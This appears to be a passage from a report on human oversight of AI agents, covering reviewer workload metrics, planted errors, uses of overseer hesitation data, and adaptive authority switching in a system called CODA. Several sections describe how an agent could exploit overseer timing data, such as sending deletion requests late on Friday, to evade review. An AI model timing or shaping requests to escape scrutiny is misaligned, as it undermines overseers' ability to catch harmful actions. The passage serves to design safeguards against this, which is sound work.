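*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds a set limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. It seems right to adjust the system rather than ask tired reviewers to concentrate harder, which rarely works for long.

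The amount of review an agent needs is also worth measuring. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. An organization that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference in reviewers' workload.

Planting errors among the requests is the most direct way to test an overseer's review, but it is slow. Suppose she gets 100 requests a day and one contains a planted error. If she has caught 12 of 20 after 20 working days, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which is far too wide a range to show whether she reviewed poorly on a given afternoon. Planting more errors would give an answer sooner, but it would also make her more alert than usual.

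Even a single obvious error may have that effect for a short time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it may not be reliable. If it is, a planted error would improve the next review but do little for later ones.

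Review times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the overseer's typical review falls from 40 seconds to six while her approval rate stays at 97%, she may have stopped reading, she may have learned the database, or the agent may be sending simpler requests. Participants who caught a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but they must have spent some of the extra time repairing it.

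Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, and 43% where they missed it. A system that assumed an idle keyboard meant the person was away would have misread much careful review. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements were not a reliable guide. Neither was confidence, which participants rated at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks they got wrong. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, provided each answer was compared with the same person's other answers. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

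Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Measures also tend to stop working once people have a reason to improve their scores. If the shop rewards long reviews, its overseers can leave requests open without reading them. If it rewards refusals, they can refuse harmless commands, and if planted errors all look alike, they will learn to recognize them. Showing each overseer her own figures and giving managers only team totals would reduce the temptation, though totals for a team of two would hide very little. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that penalize careful review. If the shop kept those targets, they would cause the hasty reviewing it was trying to detect.

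### When a system may use hesitation data

A system can respond to the same pause by giving the overseer more help or less time. The table compares five ways to use an estimate of what she is doing.

| Use | If the estimate is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the window | Her objection arrives in time | The job waits for nothing |
| Explain more | She finds the fact she was missing | She has more to read |
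| Call a second reviewer | Somebody else checks a doubtful request | A colleague loses a few minutes |
| Shorten the window | The job finishes sooner | The agent acts in the middle of her review |
| Send requests when she answers fastest | She has fewer bad interruptions | Requests arrive when she is too tired to read them |

For the old column, closing the window too early is much worse than extending it needlessly. With the earlier figures (a one in ten chance of 40 units of harm, and 0.01 units lost per minute of delay), a needless ten-minute extension loses 0.1 units. Cutting off a review that would have stopped the bad deletion loses 4 units on average, 40 times as much. An estimate that is often wrong can therefore be good enough to justify extending the window but not shortening it.

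The comparison reverses for a stolen password, but a short, fixed wait covers that case without any hesitation data.

When the agent responds to a pause by "explaining more", it should show evidence, such as a list of the column's past users, rather than a more persuasive summary. Further arguments for approval put pressure on someone who may be about to refuse. In the meal experiment, suggestions with explanations left people far worse at spotting the AI's mistakes than having no AI.

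Timing requests is the use of overseer data most open to abuse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid detection. For example, an agent could send a deletion request late on a Friday, when the overseer is likely to be less careful. A scheduler could use the same data to hold the request until Monday, so it matters a great deal whether the agent or the scheduler has access to it.

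As a safeguard, designers could keep hesitation data out of the agent's training signal. A separate program would set the response window by fixed rules, and the agent would get no more reward when the overseer answered quickly than when they answered slowly. This would remove the most direct way for training to reward the agent for hurrying people. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* has a small working example of the same principle, in which the agent must review its results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, and time spent waiting for the user doesn't count.

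Removing the data from the score is not enough, because the agent may still see the time of each answer in its transcript. If its reward depends on approval, it could learn that requests sent late in the day succeed more often. The shop would also have to hide the timestamps and base rewards on independent checks of the work. But an agent that never learns where people get stuck can't learn to write clearer requests. Developers could instead study the pauses themselves and rewrite the request form, which is slower but leaves a person to judge whether a shorter review is a better one. This separation is unproven, since none of the training experiments on interruption or asking tested it.

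### Leaving changes of authority to the human

A second safeguard would let the system recommend a change of rule but leave the decision to the overseer. CODA does this only in part. Controllers can return to Manual mode, refuse an offer, veto a takeover, or reclaim a task before the commit point, but the system can also switch modes by itself. Veyrié and colleagues call this a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation.

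CODA calculates three scores, for traffic, task load and the controller's mental strain. Each combines a current and a predicted level, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3:

score = (weight × current level) + (other weight × predicted level).

The weights add up to one. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon would score 2.5. The system moves up a mode when the largest of the three scores stays above a threshold for long enough. It uses a lower threshold for moving back down, so it doesn't keep switching between modes. If the strain estimate is missing or unreliable, CODA can't enter Proactive-Strong mode.

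That last rule is a good one because it prevents bad data from increasing the machine's authority. It also means that the strongest mode requires a confident reading of the controller's state. The printed formula takes the largest score, so high strain alone could trigger Proactive-Strong mode in light traffic. The system could then take routine tasks away from a controller who was thinking hard about one difficult problem. The accompanying description expects traffic or task load to be high as well, so the formula may be incomplete. The restriction to non-critical tasks limits the harm, but an AI agent with access to a live database has no such restriction unless somebody adds it.

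In a stricter version, the shop's system could switch from the exception rule to the consent rule by itself whenever the overseer seemed busy or unsure, but only she could switch it back. An overloaded overseer would then face a growing queue, so the shop would also have to pause some agents or find a colleague to help her. She might still choose the exception rule just to clear the queue. To prevent this, the shop could require a second person's agreement before silence counts as permission for anything irreversible, and ask for that agreement on a quiet day rather than during an outage.
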